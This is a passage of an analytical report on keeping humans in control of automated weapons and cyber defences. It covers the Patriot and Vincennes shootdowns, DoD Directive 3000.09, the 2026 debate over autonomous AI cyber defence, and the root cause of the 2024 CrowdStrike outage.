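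Patriot also did its main job in 2003. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, say that Patriot carried out these engagements in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. The missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. Nine missiles in a month was also far from a mass attack, the situation in which automatic fire makes most sense.

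### Identification, isolation and trust

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls for the friendly fire:

- The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, early warning aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share one picture of the sky. A battery could be "very much alone", with sometimes only a weak link to its own headquarters.
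- Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, not a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software.

Hawley's explanation concentrates on the operators and what the Army expected of them. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody can reliably do this, as Bainbridge had argued two decades before.

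The Army had made the task harder by shortening training after 1991 and putting less experienced people in the crews. Its own investigators later criticised the training for "rote drills" and the units for "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully correct the fault or teach operators about it.

Official policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice, Hawley writes, it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. The Tornado shootdown supports his conclusion, since a person approved the launch, as the battery required.

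Hawley had given an early version of this warning in 1992, in a paper that he and his colleagues later published as *The Human Side of Automation*. Hawley says a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. The paper's argument rests on research that was available to the Army at the time.

*Machine Failing* goes back to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed it in a fixed sequence, and soldiers tested it only at the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. The study argues that more experience would probably not have helped the operators much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. This seems too pessimistic. The British inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Tornado's attackers recognise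 it as friendly, and a report identifying White's jet as friendly was available before the shot.

CNA objects to judging human control by the final decision to fire. People had already put White in danger through several earlier choices, including where they placed the batteries and the decision not to set up protected corridors for returning aircraft. CNA also points out that people make similar mistakes without automatic weapons. Friendly fire of all kinds caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main combat phase of the war. In one case, pilots of A-10 attack aircraft were told that no friendly troops were north of a bridge in Nasiriyah, and at least 10 US Marines died in the attacks that followed.

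### Taking away the authority to fire

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each shot. This restored human control from outside the battery, but it made missile defence impractical, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request and receive permission. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries happened to have no more ballistic missiles to stop during the campaign, so the rule did no harm. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place.

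The Army tried to improve firing decisions through its own reforms without slowing them so much. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. It also developed new software and tried out a larger command post for each battalion, which would take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. The command post was similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser.

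When the Army tested the new software and command post in 2006, crews still made errors like those of 2003, including simulated friendly fire. Hawley, whose team took part in the test, thought that the crews' training had been inadequate. The results do not show how often such errors would happen in the field, because a test can pack more confusing situations into a few days than crews meet in a month of war.

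Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the system and training problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley, who had worked on the repairs, disagreed a year later. He credited the Army with real changes but said that training was not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, similar incidents still occurred, especially when operators faced unexpected situations they had not trained for.

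## Naval air defence and the rules for automatic weapons

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was diving at them.

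### Seven minutes in the Gulf

American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit one of the warships, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and captains then received clearer authority to fire before anyone fired at them. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed what followed, partly from the ship's data tapes:

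| Minutes after take-off (approximate) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Aegis detected the aircraft |
| 3 | 40 | The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and radioed warnings |
| 4 | 28 | The ship told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 5 | 20 | The captain held his fire |
| 6 | 15 | A last warning went unanswered, and the captain decided to fire |
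| 7 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided, but he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

The first of the crew's two main mistakes concerned the identification signal. The airliner was transmitting a civilian code, but an operator's console briefly showed a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airport and had not moved it to follow the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable.

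The second mistake concerned altitude. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, another operator began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed the report on without looking. He later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

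Navy medical specialists suggested that the second operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress expects an attack and unconsciously rejects evidence that doesn't fit. *Machine Failing* describes later research that puts more blame on information overload and awkward displays. An engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the finished display lacked one. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper.

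Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane that was descending. This could explain why several people reported a descent, which one man's stress explains less well.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was still approaching and did not answer. Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and was outside its air corridor. Both claims were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Pentagon disciplined nobody,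 but it planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

People were in the loop throughout. Rogers held his fire once, asked his headquarters to agree and turned the firing key himself. Human approval failed because it depended on reports that nobody checked. But the case does not prove that Aegis would have done better alone. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. If the crew had set it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, it would have killed the same passengers.

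### Degrees of automation on Aegis and Patriot

Aegis lets a captain decide before a fight how much the computer will do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare its settings with Patriot's:

| Aegis | Patriot | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Classifies each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile |
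| Identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Lets the computer classify tracks |
| Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Approves each shot at the threats the computer picks out |
| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Watches, and can halt a shot |

In Aegis, a doctrine is a rule that the crew enters in advance. Suppose a captain expects low-flying missiles from one stretch of coast. The crew could tell Aegis to fire at anything that comes from that direction below 100 metres, travels faster than 200 metres a second and gives no friendly reply (the numbers are invented). Flight 655, at about 4,000 metres, was too high to meet those conditions, however frightened the crew were. A missile diving from high altitude would not meet them either, so the ship would need a separate rule for such missiles, and a broad enough rule could include airliners.

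Aegis and Patriot work in much the same way, but the Navy and the Army used them differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's normal mode. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and its 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human, and conclude that neither approach removes the risk.

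That conclusion seems right, but the contrast is less clear in the accidents themselves. A person approved the Patriot shot at the British Tornado, just as Rogers approved the shot at Flight 655. There is also little sign that the Vincennes crew distrusted Aegis. The officer who advised Rogers trusted his colleagues so much that he did not check their reports against Aegis. Training sailors to be sceptical of machines would not have corrected this.

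### Phalanx and the decision to switch on

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use as a last defence against missiles, can fire without anyone approving the shot. In automatic mode it finds a target, calculates whether it threatens the ship, fires, and corrects its aim. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. The crew decide when to switch on automatic mode and can stop the gun firing.

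When two missiles hit USS Stark in 1987, its Phalanx gun did not fire at either of them because the crew had left it on standby. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for the gun. An officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within range. The aircraft's two crew members ejected safely.

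Ceasing fire in time is harder. Phalanx can fire 75 rounds a second and holds about 1,550, so it can empty its magazine in roughly 21 seconds. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds hit another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

Such accidents are rare enough that navies have kept the automatic mode. Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship from less than two kilometres away, so Phalanx has an easier task than a crew trying to identify an aircraft 20 miles away. Crews can also keep friendly aircraft out of Phalanx's range, which is much harder with a long-range missile system.

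### Friendly fire and drone defence since 2024

Houthi forces in Yemen began firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the region, told CBS in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming ballistic missile. In January 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down.

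In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The ship had been defending itself against Houthi attacks, and its captain mistook the jet for a missile. Both crew members ejected safely. The ship also fired a missile at a second F/A-18 but missed.

The Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain had been wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, and that the crew did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. Faulty identification equipment and too little training had also contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Aboard Vincennes, too, nobody corrected the mistaken report that the aircraft was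 diving.

Three days after the Gettysburg incident, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed after it was damaged near Grozny, in Russia, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the airliner during a Ukrainian drone attack. Russia has not published enough information to show whether a person or a computer chose the target.

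These incidents show that air and sea can be confusing. In 1988, commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. This complicates the argument of *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), in which a former US Army Ranger opposes letting machines decide whom to kill in ground combat but thinks they may be suitable at high altitude or over open ocean, where he sees less to confuse them.

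Ukraine faces large numbers of slow targets. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys. A typical attack drone flies at around 180 kilometres an hour, so if a radar detects it 30 kilometres away, the defenders have ten minutes. That is long enough for a pilot on the ground to steer a small interceptor drone towards it and look at it through a camera. If each interception takes one pilot ten minutes, then

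*810 drones × 10 minutes = 135 pilot-hours*

This is about 17 pilots working without a break for eight hours. Ukraine needs far more, because the drones arrive in clusters across a large country and many interceptors miss. The main constraint on human control here is the number of trained pilots, not their reaction time. Ukrainian manufacturers have responded by automating the last few hundred metres of each interceptor's flight, after the pilot has chosen the target.

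Israel's Iron Dome automatically predicts where each rocket will land, so crews can ignore those heading for empty ground and concentrate on the rest. When Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, several countries' forces helped intercept them, which made it even more important for each force to know which aircraft were friendly.

The United States is also trying to get counter-drone weapons to its forces faster. A spokesperson for the responsible task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The Pentagon issued a revised version of its guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These orders speed up approval for buying and fielding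 weapons, not for firing them, but they could leave less time to find the kind of display fault that contributed to the Vincennes disaster. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics said AI may outpace people's ability to check targets in offensive operations (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on automatic weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last substantially revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each shot. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the revision came out that the directive bans no particular weapon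 (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against a time-critical or mass attack, if an operator supervises them and they select objects, not people, as targets. A gun like Phalanx fits this description. Exempt weapons are still subject to the requirement for human judgement, which the operator can meet by choosing when to switch the weapon on and watching it work.

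America's allies use similarly flexible wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Such wording can cover both a five-second missile defence and a ten-minute drone interception, but it makes violations hard to identify, as with the US Army's undefined "positive human control" over Patriot.

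President Trump ordered a new revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to complete it and required annual reviews after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Gallego's office. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions, because people often confuse operator-supervised weapons with other kinds of autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous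 Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that senators were working on their own rules.

### The five-second proposal

Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants Congress to set a minimum time for human judgement. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, she proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms", such as ships and aircraft. It would exempt defences against incoming rockets, shells and missiles, and commanders could waive it when necessary.

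She bases the number partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. These results are only a rough guide for weapons crews, because a driver can look at the road, while a missile operator sees symbols on a screen.

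The main objection, which Viteznik acknowledges, is that an enemy without such a rule would act first. How much five seconds matters depends on the target. Suppose a ship detects three kinds of threat at 25 kilometres:

| Threat | Assumed speed | Time until it arrives | Share used by a five-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 50 metres a second | 500 seconds | 1% |
| Cruise missile | 300 metres a second | 83 seconds | 6% |
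| Supersonic missile | 1,000 metres a second | 25 seconds | 20% |

The wait is a disadvantage only against the fastest missiles, which the proposal already exempts. Flight 655 was closing at five or six miles a minute, so it would have come about half a mile closer during a five-second wait. Viteznik also points out that Aegis and Patriot crews already have a few seconds to intervene. The disadvantage could be greater in a fight between large numbers of automatic weapons, where delays might add up, but there is little public evidence about this.

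The exemption for incoming missiles is a bigger weakness. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was a missile, and the captain of Gettysburg thought the same of the F/A-18 when he fired at it. Under the proposed rule, both could have fired immediately, because the exemption would depend on what they believed the target was. The rule would have covered Vincennes, whose crew thought they were facing a fighter. But 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and the officer advising Rogers still did not look at the altitude on his own console.

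## Automatic cyber defence and the CrowdStrike outage

Many companies let security software disconnect a suspicious computer from their network without human approval. An intruder can spread before a person has read the alert, and if the software was wrong, staff can usually reconnect the computer within minutes. But some mistakes in automatic defence are much harder to reverse. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed.

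### From Slammer to 29 minutes

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers. The paper reports at least 75,000 infected computers. Slammer was nearly a hundred times faster than Code Red, an earlier worm, because its copies did not wait for a reply from one computer before trying the next.

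At the initial pace, a single infected computer would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes:

*75,000 ≈ 2^16.2, and 16.2 doublings × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds*

The real worm slowed down as its copies competed for network capacity, but people still could not keep up. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, called the human response ineffective. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* concluded that only a widespread automatic shutdown could stop such a worm. That is true once a worm is loose, but Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and patched computers were safe however slowly their owners reacted.

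Most serious intrusions today involve people who break into one computer and then look for others. Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time the intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminals' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. These figures may not represent attacks in general, because they come from intrusions that CrowdStrike's own staff observed and the company sells software to stop such intrusions.

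If a security team takes five minutes to notice an alert, 15 to decide that it is real and five to disconnect the computer, its 25-minute response is slightly faster than the average intruder but far too slow for the fastest one. The team loses even that small margin if the alert waits behind others or arrives when nobody is on duty.

### What happens after an alert

Suppose an employee of an accounting firm opens an infected attachment. A typical automatic response has five steps:

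1. **Detect.** A program on her laptop, called a sensor, records that a document has started another program, which is now reading saved passwords.
2. **Score.** The security software combines this with other evidence. Her account has just logged in to a file server she has never used, which makes an attack more likely.
3. **Contain.** If the score is high enough, the software cuts the laptop off from the rest of the network and suspends her account.
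4. **Investigate.** An analyst reads the record and decides whether the attack was real.
5. **Restore.** If it was a false alarm, the analyst reconnects the laptop. If not, staff remove the intruder's software and reset her password first.

The analyst becomes involved after the containment instead of before it. The firm no longer approves each containment, but it still sets the threshold in advance and can reverse the action afterwards.

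In May 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a feature in its Defender software that automatically isolates a compromised computer, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*. The isolated computer can still reach Microsoft's security services, so analysts can examine it remotely. Microsoft limits how long the isolation lasts and lets staff end it sooner. Staff can also re-enable an account that the software has suspended, according to Microsoft.

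The more an action costs when the alert is false, the more likely a firm is to keep a person in the loop. The ranking below is approximate, and practice varies between firms:

| Action | Cost if the alert was false | How staff undo it | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a file | One program will not run | Release the file | Software |
| Isolate a computer | One person cannot work | Reconnect it | Software for laptops if it is confident, a person for important servers |
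| Disable an account | One person loses access to everything | Re-enable the account | Software if it is confident, a person for key administrators |
| Install a patch | Other programs may stop working | Remove the patch or restore a backup | Software on office computers, staff on servers after testing |
| Shut a service | Every customer loses it | Restart it, though lost business may not return | A person |

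An action can also remove the means of undoing it. If software suspends the only administrator who can re-enable accounts, nobody can reverse the suspension.

### False alarms

How confident should the software be before it acts? Waiting for an analyst gives a real intruder more time, while acting at once disrupts work if the alert is false. If *D* is the extra damage an intruder would do during the wait, and *C* is the cost of acting on a false alert, then acting at once is cheaper on average when

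*probability that the attack is real > C / (C + D)*

Suppose the wait would cost the accounting firm £20,000 if the attack were real. Isolating a laptop by mistake costs £200 in lost work, so the threshold is £200 / £20,200, or about 1%. Shutting down the system its clients use to file tax returns would cost £180,000, which puts the threshold at 90%.

Few firms would isolate laptops on a 1% suspicion, and Microsoft's software isolates them only when confidence is high. One reason is that staff would soon object if 99 out of 100 isolations were mistakes. Another is that the formula treats each error as separate, whereas a faulty detection rule can flag the same harmless program on every computer at once. If it isolates 5,000 laptops, the firm loses at least £1 million, and probably more because its help desk cannot reconnect them all in minutes.

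Independent figures on how often automatic containment is wrong are hard to find, but there is better evidence about the alerts that human analysts handle. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed staff in security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks. The analysts reported very high rates of false alarms, but attributed most of them to real events with an innocent explanation. For example, an administrator copying thousands of files at midnight may look like a thief. Detecting the copying more accurately would not help, because the software would also need information showing that someone had asked her to do it.

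Even blocking a file can cause serious disruption. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantine it on many computers running Windows XP. Some lost their network connection and others restarted repeatedly.

### The 2026 argument over approval

In 2026 several writers called for giving defensive AI more freedom to act. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wanted to take it "off the leash" so that it could repair systems at machine speed. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, was more cautious and urged security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before automatic decisions outpaced human control.

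An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argued that human review of software patches is, in some cases, "the step that ensures we lose". It cited the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. AI tools can now both find a flaw and write a patch for it, but the patch then waits for a human reviewer.

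The article also suggested that reviewers sometimes check very little, citing Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica exposed in 2025. Pentagon rules restricted foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so engineers in China wrote changes and American escorts entered them. The escorts often did not understand the work they were approving. Such reviewers slow a firm down without protecting it, much as Hawley said of poorly trained Patriot crews.

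Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in a September post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026), why defenders cannot simply copy attackers. The post followed a summer in which AI models had entered real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon opened with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems political. An attacker's program can detect whether a break-in worked, but a defender often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a patch that takes down the VPN employees use to connect from outside can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

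Failures do much more harm to a defender than to an attacker, even if the defender's AI is much more reliable. Suppose an attacker's AI tries to break into 1,000 companies and succeeds at 1% of them. The attacker gets into ten and loses little from the 990 failures. If a defender's AI makes 1,000 changes to live systems and gets 99% right, the defender has ten faults to repair, and one of them may have stopped the business.

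Chismon said that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy was an unsolved problem. He advised starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise says AI agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks.

The NCSC still wants autonomous defence eventually. It is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, whose AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reported that the agents might not need human intervention. The plan also includes automatically blocking known malicious sites nationwide, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

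The case for removing approval is incomplete because the Zero Day Clock measures how soon anyone first exploits a flaw, which may be long before a typical company faces an attack. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But a firm that waits for such a rise before changing its procedures may act too late.

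Both sides accept that the right amount of human control depends on the action. The Cipher Brief article proposed separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and for narrow and broad effects. The NCSC's framework assesses an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Under either scheme, software could isolate a laptop at once, while a person would decide whether to shut down a hospital's records system. Patches are harder to classify because one that is easy to remove from a single computer may be very hard to remove from a million. Reversibility alone would be a poor guide, since the CrowdStrike update that caused the July 2024 outage was a small settings file that the company could withdraw at any time.

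### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor activity across the whole computer, and an intruder cannot easily switch it off. But an error there can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

The company had two ways of updating the sensor. It released new versions of the software in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which gave the existing software new detection settings, skipped these stages. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told a U.S. House subcommittee that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each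 one to all customers in a single session.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had gone unnoticed for months:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor gained the ability to inspect messages that programs on a computer send to each other. The definition of this feature listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
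2. In March and April CrowdStrike sent out four sets of rules that used the feature. Each had a wildcard in the 21st position, meaning that any value would do, so the sensor never looked for the missing one. The company's tests used a wildcard there too.
3. On 19 July the company sent out two more sets of rules. One required a particular value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's checking software approved it because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
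4. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st value, reached past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

Like Knight Capital's abandoned trading code, the fault was harmless until someone sent an input that activated it. CrowdStrike had gained confidence in the feature from four successful releases, but none of them had tested the broken part.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The average was about 109,000 devices a minute, more than ten times Slammer's pace going by the researchers' minimum count. Many of the computers belonged to organisations that run essential services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, and the outage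 disrupted surgery and emergency calls, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

### Why withdrawal did not revive the computers

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been switched off or offline during the 78 minutes, but did little for those that had already crashed. When a crashed computer restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the faulty file from the disk and crashed Windows again, usually before it could download a replacement. A few computers recovered after several restarts, probably because they downloaded the corrected file in time.

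For most of the others, someone had to repair the computer by hand. The procedure in Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* was to start Windows in safe mode (with only its basic functions), delete the faulty file and restart. If the disk was encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, this could also require a recovery key. Some organisations could not access their keys because of the outage, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

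If each repair took 15 minutes, and every computer needed one, the work would come to

*8.5 million × 15 minutes ≈ 2.1 million hours*

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. Most of the harm came from the last term of the loss formula, the harm that continues after the stop. Even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in ten minutes, hundreds of thousands of computers would probably still have needed repair. The company could normally correct a sensor remotely, but only if the computer stayed on long enough to receive the correction.

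### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every field with specific values instead of wildcards. These repairs deal with this fault and similar ones. Staged release also limits the damage from faults nobody has anticipated.

Rapid updates now go first to CrowdStrike's own systems, then to customers who volunteer to receive them early, and finally to everyone else. The company watches for crashes at each stage and can withdraw an update before it goes further. "We are now treating the content updates as code," Meyers said, as CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reported. Under this system, the July fault would probably have crashed the company's own Windows computers first and never reached customers. If it had reached the first group of customers, and they had held 1% of the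 affected computers, it would have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, assuming CrowdStrike again took 78 minutes to react.

Customers can now also delay or refuse rapid updates. Meyers told the House subcommittee that CrowdStrike cannot overrule this choice, even for an urgent threat. A hospital that waits a day is safer from a faulty update but gets protection against new methods of attack a day later. Delaying the July update would have done little harm, because its purpose was to collect data on possible new techniques, but CrowdStrike sent it by the same fast route as urgent updates.

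At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that a faulty update from Symantec, a competitor of CrowdStrike, had also crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates gradually, built a way to restore computers automatically to a working state, and removed code from the kernel. CrowdStrike could have learned from these changes. In 2024 it already released its software in stages, but it exempted the updates it sent most often.

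Some of CrowdStrike's competitors say that updates should run outside the kernel, where a fault would stop only one program. Meyers replied that protecting Windows without kernel access would be very difficult, partly because intruders try to disable security software. Microsoft has been working with security companies on ways to move more of their functions out of the kernel.

### How quickly to patch

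AI tools are also increasing the number of patches organisations have to install. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, according to the article in The Cipher Brief. Many of the flaws had survived decades of expert review.

Delaying a patch leaves the flaw open to attackers, but installing the patch untested risks the kind of disruption Chismon warned about.

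Suppose a company has an urgent patch for its website. It can test the patch first, install it everywhere at once, or try it briefly on a few servers. Each day without the patch, there is a 2% chance of an attack that would cost £1 million. The patch itself has a 1% chance of breaking the website, which would cost £500,000, and an hour's trial on a few spare servers would reveal nine out of ten such faults.

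| Choice | Expected cost of an attack | Expected cost of a faulty patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a day, finding every fault | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| Install everywhere at once | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Try on a few servers for an hour | £830 | £500 | £1,330 |

The short trial is the cheapest choice here, and software can run it without waiting for anyone's approval. But if attackers were faster and the chance of an attack rose to 1% an hour, the trial would cost about £10,500 on average, and installing the patch everywhere at once would be cheaper.

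## Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors and trains

Operators of nuclear reactors and trains let a machine make the fast decision to stop, because stopping is nearly always safer than carrying on. People then take their time deciding whether to start again. These operators usually face an easier choice than a hospital dealing with a cyber intruder, where shutting down the records system can do as much harm as the intruder.

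### Safe states

This arrangement works only if the system can stop in a safe state. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of a crane driver. Few things can go wrong with the crane, the driver can easily recognise them, and the right response is always to stop.

A stationary train is usually safe too, but not everywhere. In November 1972 a Japanese crew followed their rules and stopped a burning train inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, where 30 people died. The railway later told crews to drive a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping.

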